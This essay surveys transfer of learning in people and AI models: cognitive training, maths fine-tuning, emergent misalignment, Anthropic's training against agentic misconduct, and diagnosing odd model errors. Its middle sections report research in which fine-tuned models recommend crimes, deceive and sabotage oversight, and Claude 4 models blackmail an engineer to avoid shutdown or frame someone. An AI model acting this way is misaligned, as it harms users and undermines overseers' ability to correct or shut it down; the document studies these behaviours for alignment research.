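At the start of the twentieth century, many teachers defended Latin and geometry as general training for the mind. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one of their small experiments, people practised judging the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres until they were much more accurate. Their judgments of other shapes in the same size range improved 44% as much, and their judgments of larger rectangles 30%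 as much. Practice judging lines about an inch long cut errors to a quarter of their earlier level but did not improve judgments of lines 6 to 12 inches long. People who practised picking out the verbs in a text got faster and missed fewer of them. When they looked for other parts of speech, they were slightly faster than before the practice but missed more than twice as many.

Thorndike and Woodworth explained this with a theory of *identical elements*, in which practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements, such as a fact, a habit or a step in a procedure. On this view, Latin helps with Spanish because many of the words are related, not because it strengthens the memory. The theory is hard to test, though, because nobody can list all the elements of a task in advance, so someone who finds transfer can always say that the tasks must have shared one.

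*When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, 2002) makes the distance between tasks easier to describe by separating what a person has learned from the context in which they must use it. A fixed routine, such as long division, is narrower than a principle, such as checking a result by a second method. It also matters whether somebody tells the learner to use the skill or the learner has to notice that it applies. The context can change in six ways: subject matter, place, time since learning, purpose, social setting and the form of the task. If a trainee pharmacist learns to calculate doses in a classroom and calculates them three years later with a nurse waiting at the counter, the subject is nearly the same but most other parts of the context are very different. An experiment can therefore show near transfer in one respect and far transfer in another, and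 two researchers who disagree about whether far transfer happens may mean different distances.

Most experiments on far transfer concern cognitive training, exercises meant to improve thinking in general. In a typical exercise, people see a stream of letters and say whether each matches the one two places back. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined existing meta-analyses that covered more than 300 samples of children, adults and older people. Training working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, improved performance on other memory tasks, but its effects on distant abilities such as reasoning and language were small or absent. The same was true of training in chess, music and video games.

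Even the small effects depended on what the trained group was compared with. In many experiments the control group does nothing between the first test and the second. The trained group spends weeks with enthusiastic researchers and expects to do better, which may be enough to make people try harder. An *active control group* also gets an engaging programme, but without the ingredient that is supposed to work. When Sala and colleagues allowed for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far-transfer effect was zero. The true variation around that average was also zero, so there was no sign that a few programmes worked while most did not.

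They call this lack of generalization an invariant of human cognition, but experiments lasting weeks or months can't support a claim that broad. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points. Schooling is much longer and more varied than the training in those experiments, although it's unclear whether it improves a general ability or a collection of skills that IQ tests happen to use. For employers, the shorter programmes are mostly a warning about test scores. An applicant who has practised a memory test for six weeks will score higher on it but probably reason no better, so the score will overstate how well the applicant will handle a job that needs reasoning.

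### A surgical simulator

Simulators can work much better than general brain training because their designers build in elements of the job. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon passes long instruments through small cuts and watches a flat screen. The instruments pivot where they enter the body, so moving a handle to the left sends the tip to the right, and beginners have to learn to allow for this reversal without thinking.

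Neal Seymour and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to their usual training, either alone or with added practice on a simulator. The simulator group practised until they matched a standard set by experienced surgeons. They gripped a ball on the screen with one instrument and burned small targets off it with another, using a foot pedal, and saw no organs. Each trainee then separated a real patient's gallbladder from the liver, alongside a senior surgeon who didn't know which trainees had used the simulator. Reviewers who also didn't know counted errors in videos of the operations and found an average of 1.19 per operation in the simulator group and 7.38 in the other. The simulator group worked 29% faster, and the others were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn the wrong tissue.

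With eight people in each group, the true size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial covered one stage of one operation and doesn't show that any trainee was ready to operate alone. But it does show that a task can share the right elements with a job while looking nothing like it. A film of gallbladder surgery looks far more like the operation than a ball on a screen does, but watching it would not have taught the trainees to reverse their hand movements.

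### From mathematics to other skills in AI models

Experiments of this kind are easier with AI models, because a developer can copy a model, train each copy differently and compare the results. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Some copies had *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. A larger model wrote these examples, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Another copy had *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts each problem itself and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks each. For supervised fine-tuning, it shows whichever of two versions was better at mathematics.

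| Benchmarks | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The model learned a lot of mathematics with both methods, but the supervised copy lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared more than 20 models trained by other developers. A buyer who saw only a high mathematics score could not have known which kind of model produced it.

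Some of these gains and losses probably have little to do with ability. The largest gain was on ACPBench, which asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about plans. The untrained model scored 10.7%, worse than guessing, and every trained copy scored between 65% and 70%. The untrained model probably often failed to answer in a form the marking program could read. Without this benchmark, the supervised copy's average for other reasoning rises only from 36.6 to 37.5, while the reinforcement copy's rises to 46.2.

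ACPBench also distorts the study's summary measure, the Transferability Index. For a group of benchmarks $g$, the index is

$$\text{TI}_g = \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}} \times 100,$$

where $\Delta R$ is the average gain relative to each starting score. A supervised copy that had learned from shorter solutions, without long reasoning, improved only from 27.7 to 32.3 in mathematics. Yet its index for other reasoning was 741, against 80 for the reinforcement copy. The low starting score on ACPBench made one relative gain enormous, and the small gain in mathematics made the divisor tiny.

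The losses also need careful interpretation. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information, the supervised copy fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% is unlikely to reflect ignorance. The copy had learned to deliberate about everything. When asked for a short resignation email, it produced words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Huan and colleagues counted 158 places in its response where training had changed how the model ranked the word it used, compared with 14 for the reinforcement copy. They suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes a model less. That explains why the reinforcement copy kept its old abilities, but not why it got better at coding.

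Later experiments complicate the comparison between the two methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from supervised mathematics training when training was as short as in the original study, but longer training gave a different result. It also cites work by Hou and colleagues suggesting that the size of the gap depends on where the worked solutions come from. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning does less damage after mathematics-only training, but it found limited gains outside mathematics. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still described how far reinforcement learning transfers as actively debated. Supervised training can damage other skills, but how much depends on details that a buyer is unlikely to know.

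Transfer also depends on direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one of four kinds of problem at a time. Whichever kind it was trained on, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by about 20 percentage points. Training on other subjects raised its science scores somewhat, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it had been trained on logic or puzzles.

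If training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics as much as training on mathematics does, it is probably not adding mathematical facts. A simpler explanation is that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in its original training, and that any practice at working through problems led it to use what it had learned. Logic puzzles may need procedures that it had not learned. The theory of identical elements fits both results if a general habit, such as working step by step, counts as an element. This also means that a large improvement after brief training on something else is better evidence of what a model had already learned than of what the brief training added.

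### Insecure code and broadly bad conduct

The effects of training have so far spread less widely than its designers hoped, but in one well-known experiment on conduct they spread much further than expected. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. Researchers call behaviour *misaligned* when it goes against what developers and users intend, and they call its spread from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

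*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how far the misalignment had spread, since the selected questions may be the ones that show it best.

Two controls helped narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The effect also did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for an educational purpose. The code in those examples had the same flaws, but supplying it was an honest answer to the request rather than a betrayal of the user.

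In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it well beyond code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Every dataset of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while matching datasets of correct advice did not. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. The spread from narrow training to broad misalignment is surprising in human terms, because among Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, cheating in one way correlated only about 0.2 with cheating in another.

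Wang and colleagues got the same kind of spread without giving the model bad examples to copy, by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. When they rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, the model deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

### Explanations of the spread

Car maintenance and bank robbery have no facts or procedures in common, but the same sort of character might give bad advice about both. Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, real and fictional, and can imitate most of them. According to the leading explanation, training on examples of bad advice strengthens a villainous persona that the model could already imitate, and the model then answers every question in that persona.

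Wang and colleagues looked for such personas in GPT-4o's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained copies. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice. The persona was easy to displace, since further training on just 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

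Nadaf intervened in a similar way in an open model with 14 billion parameters, but found the relevant pattern of activity before any bad training. He had the model read the same text twice, with its author described first as reckless and then as careful, and recorded the difference in activity. Blocking this pattern throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model without the bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The experiment is weaker evidence for the persona explanation than it appears, because the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which could by itself explain why misalignment didn't spread.

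Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such persona features in four open models back to stories about villains and domination in a collection of web pages. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did. It appears that a model can be trained on stories about villains without becoming misaligned, as long as the training doesn't put the villain in the assistant's place.

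Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training predicted which questions it would affect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, models went back and forth between good and bad conduct as the training changed. It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues' quick repair depended on a similar incidental difference between examples.

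Even the result of the educational-code control doesn't hold in every model. In Nadaf's model, training on insecure code made 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned, while training on the same code with an educational purpose made 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned, reversing the original order. The effect of intent showed up only in a more sensitive measure, the direction of the first training step. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates can change substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and it treats why such narrow training spreads so widely as an open question. It is well established that bad conduct can spread from narrow training, but the rates are much less certain, and someone assessing a particular model should not rely on rates measured in another.

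### Training for good conduct

Developers want good conduct to spread as readily. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in invented workplace dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried various ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model's average rate of misconduct was 22% across three scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

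They first tried training on near-copies of the test. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then instructed the assistant to think about its values while writing its responses, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant's actions in these examples were no better, but it now explained its ethical reasons. Training on these responses cut the misconduct rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set cut it to about 1%.

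Training directly on such dilemmas nearly solved the problem as measured by the test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put a model in a wide range of other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero without that training. In situations far from the training examples, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The test score was therefore good evidence of how Opus 4.5 would behave in other situations, but poor evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 would.

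A less similar dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, whereas in the test the assistant faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's written principles, misconduct in the test was 19%, barely below the starting rate.

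Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles, together with stories in which AIs behave well. None of the stories involved blackmail, but in the best version of this experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These are one company's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in scenarios they did not test.

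Some Anthropic researchers sound more optimistic than others about how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for specific problems. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten of them, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, which may not be true of newly discovered ones.

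### What would reconcile the findings

Bad conduct appears to spread from a narrow lesson while good conduct often does not, partly because the two are judged by different standards. Betley and colleagues' result counts as broad because some misaligned answers appeared where there had been almost none, although 94% of answers to the fixed set of questions were not judged misaligned. If a company trained away a fault in 94% of new situations but not in the other 6%, it might well say that the training had generalized poorly.

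The examples also don't determine how broadly a model should generalize from them. Ten thousand transcripts in which an assistant declines to blackmail an engineer fit the rule "behave ethically", but they fit "resist the temptation in this kind of story" just as well, and so would any number of similar transcripts. Likewise, insecure code fits both "write bad code" and "harm the user". Which rule a model ends up following must depend on something else, such as what it learned earlier, what comes with the examples, or how varied they are.

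There is some evidence for each. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, followed by identical alignment training, and the models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the same good actions worked better when the reasons for them were included, and Betley and colleagues found that training on the same bad code was harmless when the code had an educational purpose. Variety seems to strengthen the effects of both bad and good training. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data did more broad damage when it was spread over four subjects instead of one. Bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is hard to explain unless the assistant is bad in general. Kutasov and colleagues got better conduct in their dilemmas by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety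 exercises, even though the model had no use for the tools.

On this account, Lindsey need not disagree with Kutasov and colleagues. Good conduct taught through demonstrations in one setting would tend to stay in that setting, while training with reasons, principles and varied settings would help it generalize. If companies had trained many separate good habits, that would also explain weak correlations between safety benchmarks, though these have other possible causes.

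The main rival explanation is what Nadaf calls the accumulation account. Training changes the parameters that help with the narrow task, and because some of them also affect other behaviour, that behaviour changes as a side effect. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by training copies of one model on equal amounts of good and bad conduct, with and without reasons, and testing them all on the same situations at increasing distances from the training examples. If the first account is right, adding malicious reasons to bad examples should make misconduct spread further, just as ethical reasons did for good conduct. If the spread is only a side effect, reasons should matter little once the amount of training is the same. The experiment would also have to measure ordinary ability, because a model that has become worse at everything can look misaligned when it is only making mistakes.

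## Tracing a single failure to its cause

In a training experiment, researchers know what they changed, so they can trace a model's behaviour to that change. Someone who finds an odd mistake in a finished model has to work backwards to its cause. A chatbot that recommends walking to the repair shop may lack common sense, or the mention of a short distance may have misled it. These explanations lead to different predictions about how it would do in a job.

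### Why an odd error might reveal a lot

Some errors seem to rule out understanding. If a pupil explains long division perfectly and then says that 10 divided by 2 is 20, a teacher will suspect that the pupil memorised the explanation. The error then also counts against the earlier success, because whatever produced the explanation was shallower than it looked and may fail when the work differs from the test.

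AI systems sometimes succeed for shallow reasons. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network that very accurately distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. She adds that exams designed for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

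Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this last point into a formal argument. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if

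$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. If language models can misunderstand it in ways that no person would, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

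"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When models that had defined a concept correctly were asked whether something was an example of it, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

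That gap is large, but it isn't clear how much larger it is than a person's. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. To argue that people would do better, Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of errors they think no competent person would make. Developers have since replaced all seven models.

The formal argument also weakens the evidence from failures. When a person defines rhyme and then writes a bad verse, the failure suggests that they were parroting the definition, but a model may know what a rhyme is and still have trouble producing one for an unrelated reason.

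### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how someone uses that ability on a particular occasion. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), he argued that performance may be a poor guide to competence because researchers give people and machines the same task in different ways.

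Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers readily suspect a model of succeeding without the relevant competence, but seldom of failing despite having it. In one example, people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in convoluted sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

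Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can cause a model to fail. A task may demand something beyond the ability being tested, as when a model is asked to state which of two sentences is grammatical. Models often do better if researchers instead compare the probabilities they assign to the two sentences. A model may also have too little computation for the problem, in which case it succeeds when allowed to reason for longer. One process inside a model can also interfere with another, as when memorised answers to sums interfere with a general method for adding.

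People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, even to someone who has just measured them. This doesn't disqualify anyone from surveying, because surveyors use instruments. Other illusions do matter at work. Pilots approaching a lit runway over dark ground tend to fly too low, so many airports have lights that show the correct angle of descent.

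Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, but readiness depends on real ones. Evidence of competence therefore doesn't show a buyer that a model is ready. If the obstacle that causes a failure is part of the job, the model will fail at the job even if it could succeed without the obstacle. Researchers can also too easily excuse a failure by naming an obstacle afterwards. They need to test that explanation by removing the obstacle, without giving away the answer, and checking whether the errors stop.

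To diagnose a failure, the evaluator first repeats the question to find out how often the model fails, then changes one suspected cause at a time until the failures stop. The evaluator then checks how often that cause comes up in the target role and whether a remedy works there.

### Miscounted letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" as two. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so it doesn't receive the letters one by one.

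This makes counting harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could learn how many Rs each token contains and add them up, which here gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. One can test how much tokens matter by supplying the missing spelling. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) trained two versions of a small model on the same text, one with each token's spelling built in. That version counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, and found all three Rs in "strawberry". Tokens are therefore a cause of the failure, but the version with spellings still got nearly three-quarters of its counts wrong, and neither version could spell a word backwards.

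Counting itself seems to be part of the trouble. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that some small models answered "1" almost regardless of the word. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted the items in a list more accurately when the items were random strings, even though those strings took about four times as many tokens. Similar miscounts can therefore have different causes.

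Recent models are much better with short words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on counting the characters in a word or random string. With four examples in the prompt, the smallest version of Qwen3.5 was right 70% of the time and the largest 96%. But when the models had to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a long text, the best scored 6.75%. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

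Most jobs don't involve counting letters. A company that wants a model to answer complaints can ignore the strawberry error, but it matters to a company that wants the model to check 17-character vehicle identification numbers. A one-line program counts characters perfectly, so the second company should test whether the model reliably runs one.

### Irrelevant details in word problems

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review includes a problem from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, and a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model in the study did substantially worse when the problems contained irrelevant details like this.

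Those models are now old, but later ones had the same weakness. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, two irrelevant details cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) helps to isolate the cause by comparing kinds of added clause. A clause with no number in it made no measurable difference, so the extra length does not explain the drop. A clause that used a number only as description lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and one that put the same number where it seemed relevant to the calculation lowered it by about 10.

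*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that one small reasoning model gave much more attention to the distracting words when its answers were wrong than when they were right. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it writes. This fits the explanation, although the extra attention could be a result of confusion rather than its cause.

This weakness matters in far more jobs than letter counting does. A customer asking for a refund may mention the price of a taxi, the age of a child and the date of the last complaint. Deleting irrelevant details in advance would help, but that requires working out which ones are irrelevant, which is the ability in doubt. An employer should test the model on real, unedited letters, then add further irrelevant details and see whether the answers change. Stress tests of medical models work in a similar way.

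### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found an error that casts doubt on models' right answers as well as their wrong ones. In *Mirage*, they asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, without attaching any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than not, and its most common answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

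The team then ran six standard benchmarks without their images. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on average. That ratio is somewhat misleading, because guessing alone earns some marks. One of the six consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that scores 70% on it with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. But guessing can't explain what happened when Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models and radiologists without being given any X-rays. A high score on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a system can read X-rays.

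To see what the models got from the images, the team removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without them. About a quarter of the questions remained. On a benchmark of general academic subjects, GPT-5.1's score with images fell only from 76% to 67%, so it must have been getting a lot from the images. On a microscopy benchmark, its score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because most of the remaining questions were ones whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The 15.4% therefore understates what the model can see, but the original 61.5% clearly doesn't measure it either.

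In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded from Asadi and colleagues' paper that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, probably won't be vulnerable until entirely new techniques arrive. The academic benchmark doesn't support so broad a conclusion, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. They suspect that training rewarded right answers even when models could get them from the text alone, but they didn't test this.

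A clinic would face two problems. First, an upload may fail and the model may diagnose melanoma without an image. Ordinary software can prevent this by checking that a file has arrived. Second, the model may ignore an image it does receive, which that check can't detect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers given with and without the image, but treats a match only as a proxy for ignoring the image, since the image may confirm what the text suggested. A better test for the clinic is to ask the same question about a scan from a patient with a different diagnosis. If the model is using the image, its answer should change. The Stanford figures come from models that have been superseded, so the clinic would need to run this test on the model it plans to use.

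### Walking to the repair shop

Researchers have studied Weeraman's repair-shop question mostly in a version about a car wash. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car-wash question ten times in February 2026. Five models answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 28.5% chose to walk. They were choosing between two buttons and had little reason to concentrate, so a human assistant would surely do better. The figure still matters because a failure is strong evidence of unfitness only if fit candidates rarely fail in the same way.

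To find the cause, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models. Six recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made them more inclined to recommend driving at every distance, but at short distances their tendency to recommend walking outweighed it. The seventh model was correct throughout, but without treating the need for the car as decisive. It recommended driving largely because it had little tendency to recommend walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

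Models often fail to use knowledge they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and surrounded the problem with distracting numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. Models would probably succeed more often in everyday use, since the researchers selected requests that made models fail. When asked about the relevant fact without the original task, models that had failed could often supply it.

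This is a failure of performance more than competence, but many jobs would expose it, because people who ask for advice leave out what seems obvious and won't rephrase the question to help the model. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% with a prompt that made it set out the situation and the task before answering. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method scored 100% with Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but between 0% and 30% inside the kind of long prompt used in commercial products. A company that tested the method only by itself would have thought the problem was solved.

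### Has a repair reached the cause?

Developers fix well-known errors. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are gone. But a model can learn the answer to a famous question without learning anything else. Rabe and colleagues note that many models now count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly but still fail on small variants of the question.

Even new questions of the same type can mislead if they all have the same kind of answer. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car comes up will pass every one of them. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. Someone who wants their car washed should drive to the car wash, but someone who only wants to buy a gift card there should walk. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when it is necessary,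 and $p_R$ how often it does so when it isn't, its *selectivity* is

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0, the same as one that always says "walk".

| | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
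| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered all the ordinary questions correctly but ranked only fourth of ten models on selectivity. The human score is slightly inflated, because the raters' agreement also determined which pairs went into the test. The models also still had the original weakness. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. These results are from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

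The pairs also show when a remedy only makes a model more cautious. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions its goal required, it did no better where the hidden condition applied, and it chose the demanding option 5 percentage points more often where the condition didn't apply.

A convincing follow-up therefore needs new questions that share the suspected cause but not the famous wording, along with versions where the right answer is reversed. It also needs one version that states the hidden fact outright and another that instead adds an irrelevant clause of the same length. If only stating the fact helps, the model was overlooking it. The evaluator should then repeat the test with the full prompt, tools and documents the model will have in deployment.

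Even a confirmed cause doesn't settle whether the model is ready, because that depends on how often the cause comes up. If it is present in a share $c$ of cases, produces an error in a share $e$ of those, and reviewers miss a share $m$ of the errors, the share of all cases that go wrong because of it is

$$c \times e \times m.$$

Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess claims. Stray numbers appear in 60% of claims and cause an error in 5% of those, and reviewers miss half the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 1.5% of all claims. Suppose also that one claim in a thousand requires counting characters. The model gets half of these wrong and reviewers again miss half the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 0.025% of all claims. Stray numbers would therefore affect 60 times as many claims as miscounts, even though the miscounts would look far sillier in a screenshot.

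## How people generalize from what they have seen

People who see a screenshot of a chatbot's silly mistake form opinions about where else it will fail, even though the screenshot doesn't show how often the cause of the mistake will come up in a particular job. Researchers have measured such opinions by showing people a system's answer and asking what else they expect it to get right. To find out whether those expectations are justified, researchers also have to compare them with the system's actual performance.

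### What one answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments through an online survey. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, chemistry, arithmetic and moral philosophy. The survey didn't name the models, so people couldn't rely on a brand's reputation.

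If $b(x)$ is someone's belief that the model will answer question $x$ correctly, and $b(x \mid x')$ is that belief after they have seen its answer to question $x'$, the change is

$$\Delta = b(x \mid x') - b(x).$$

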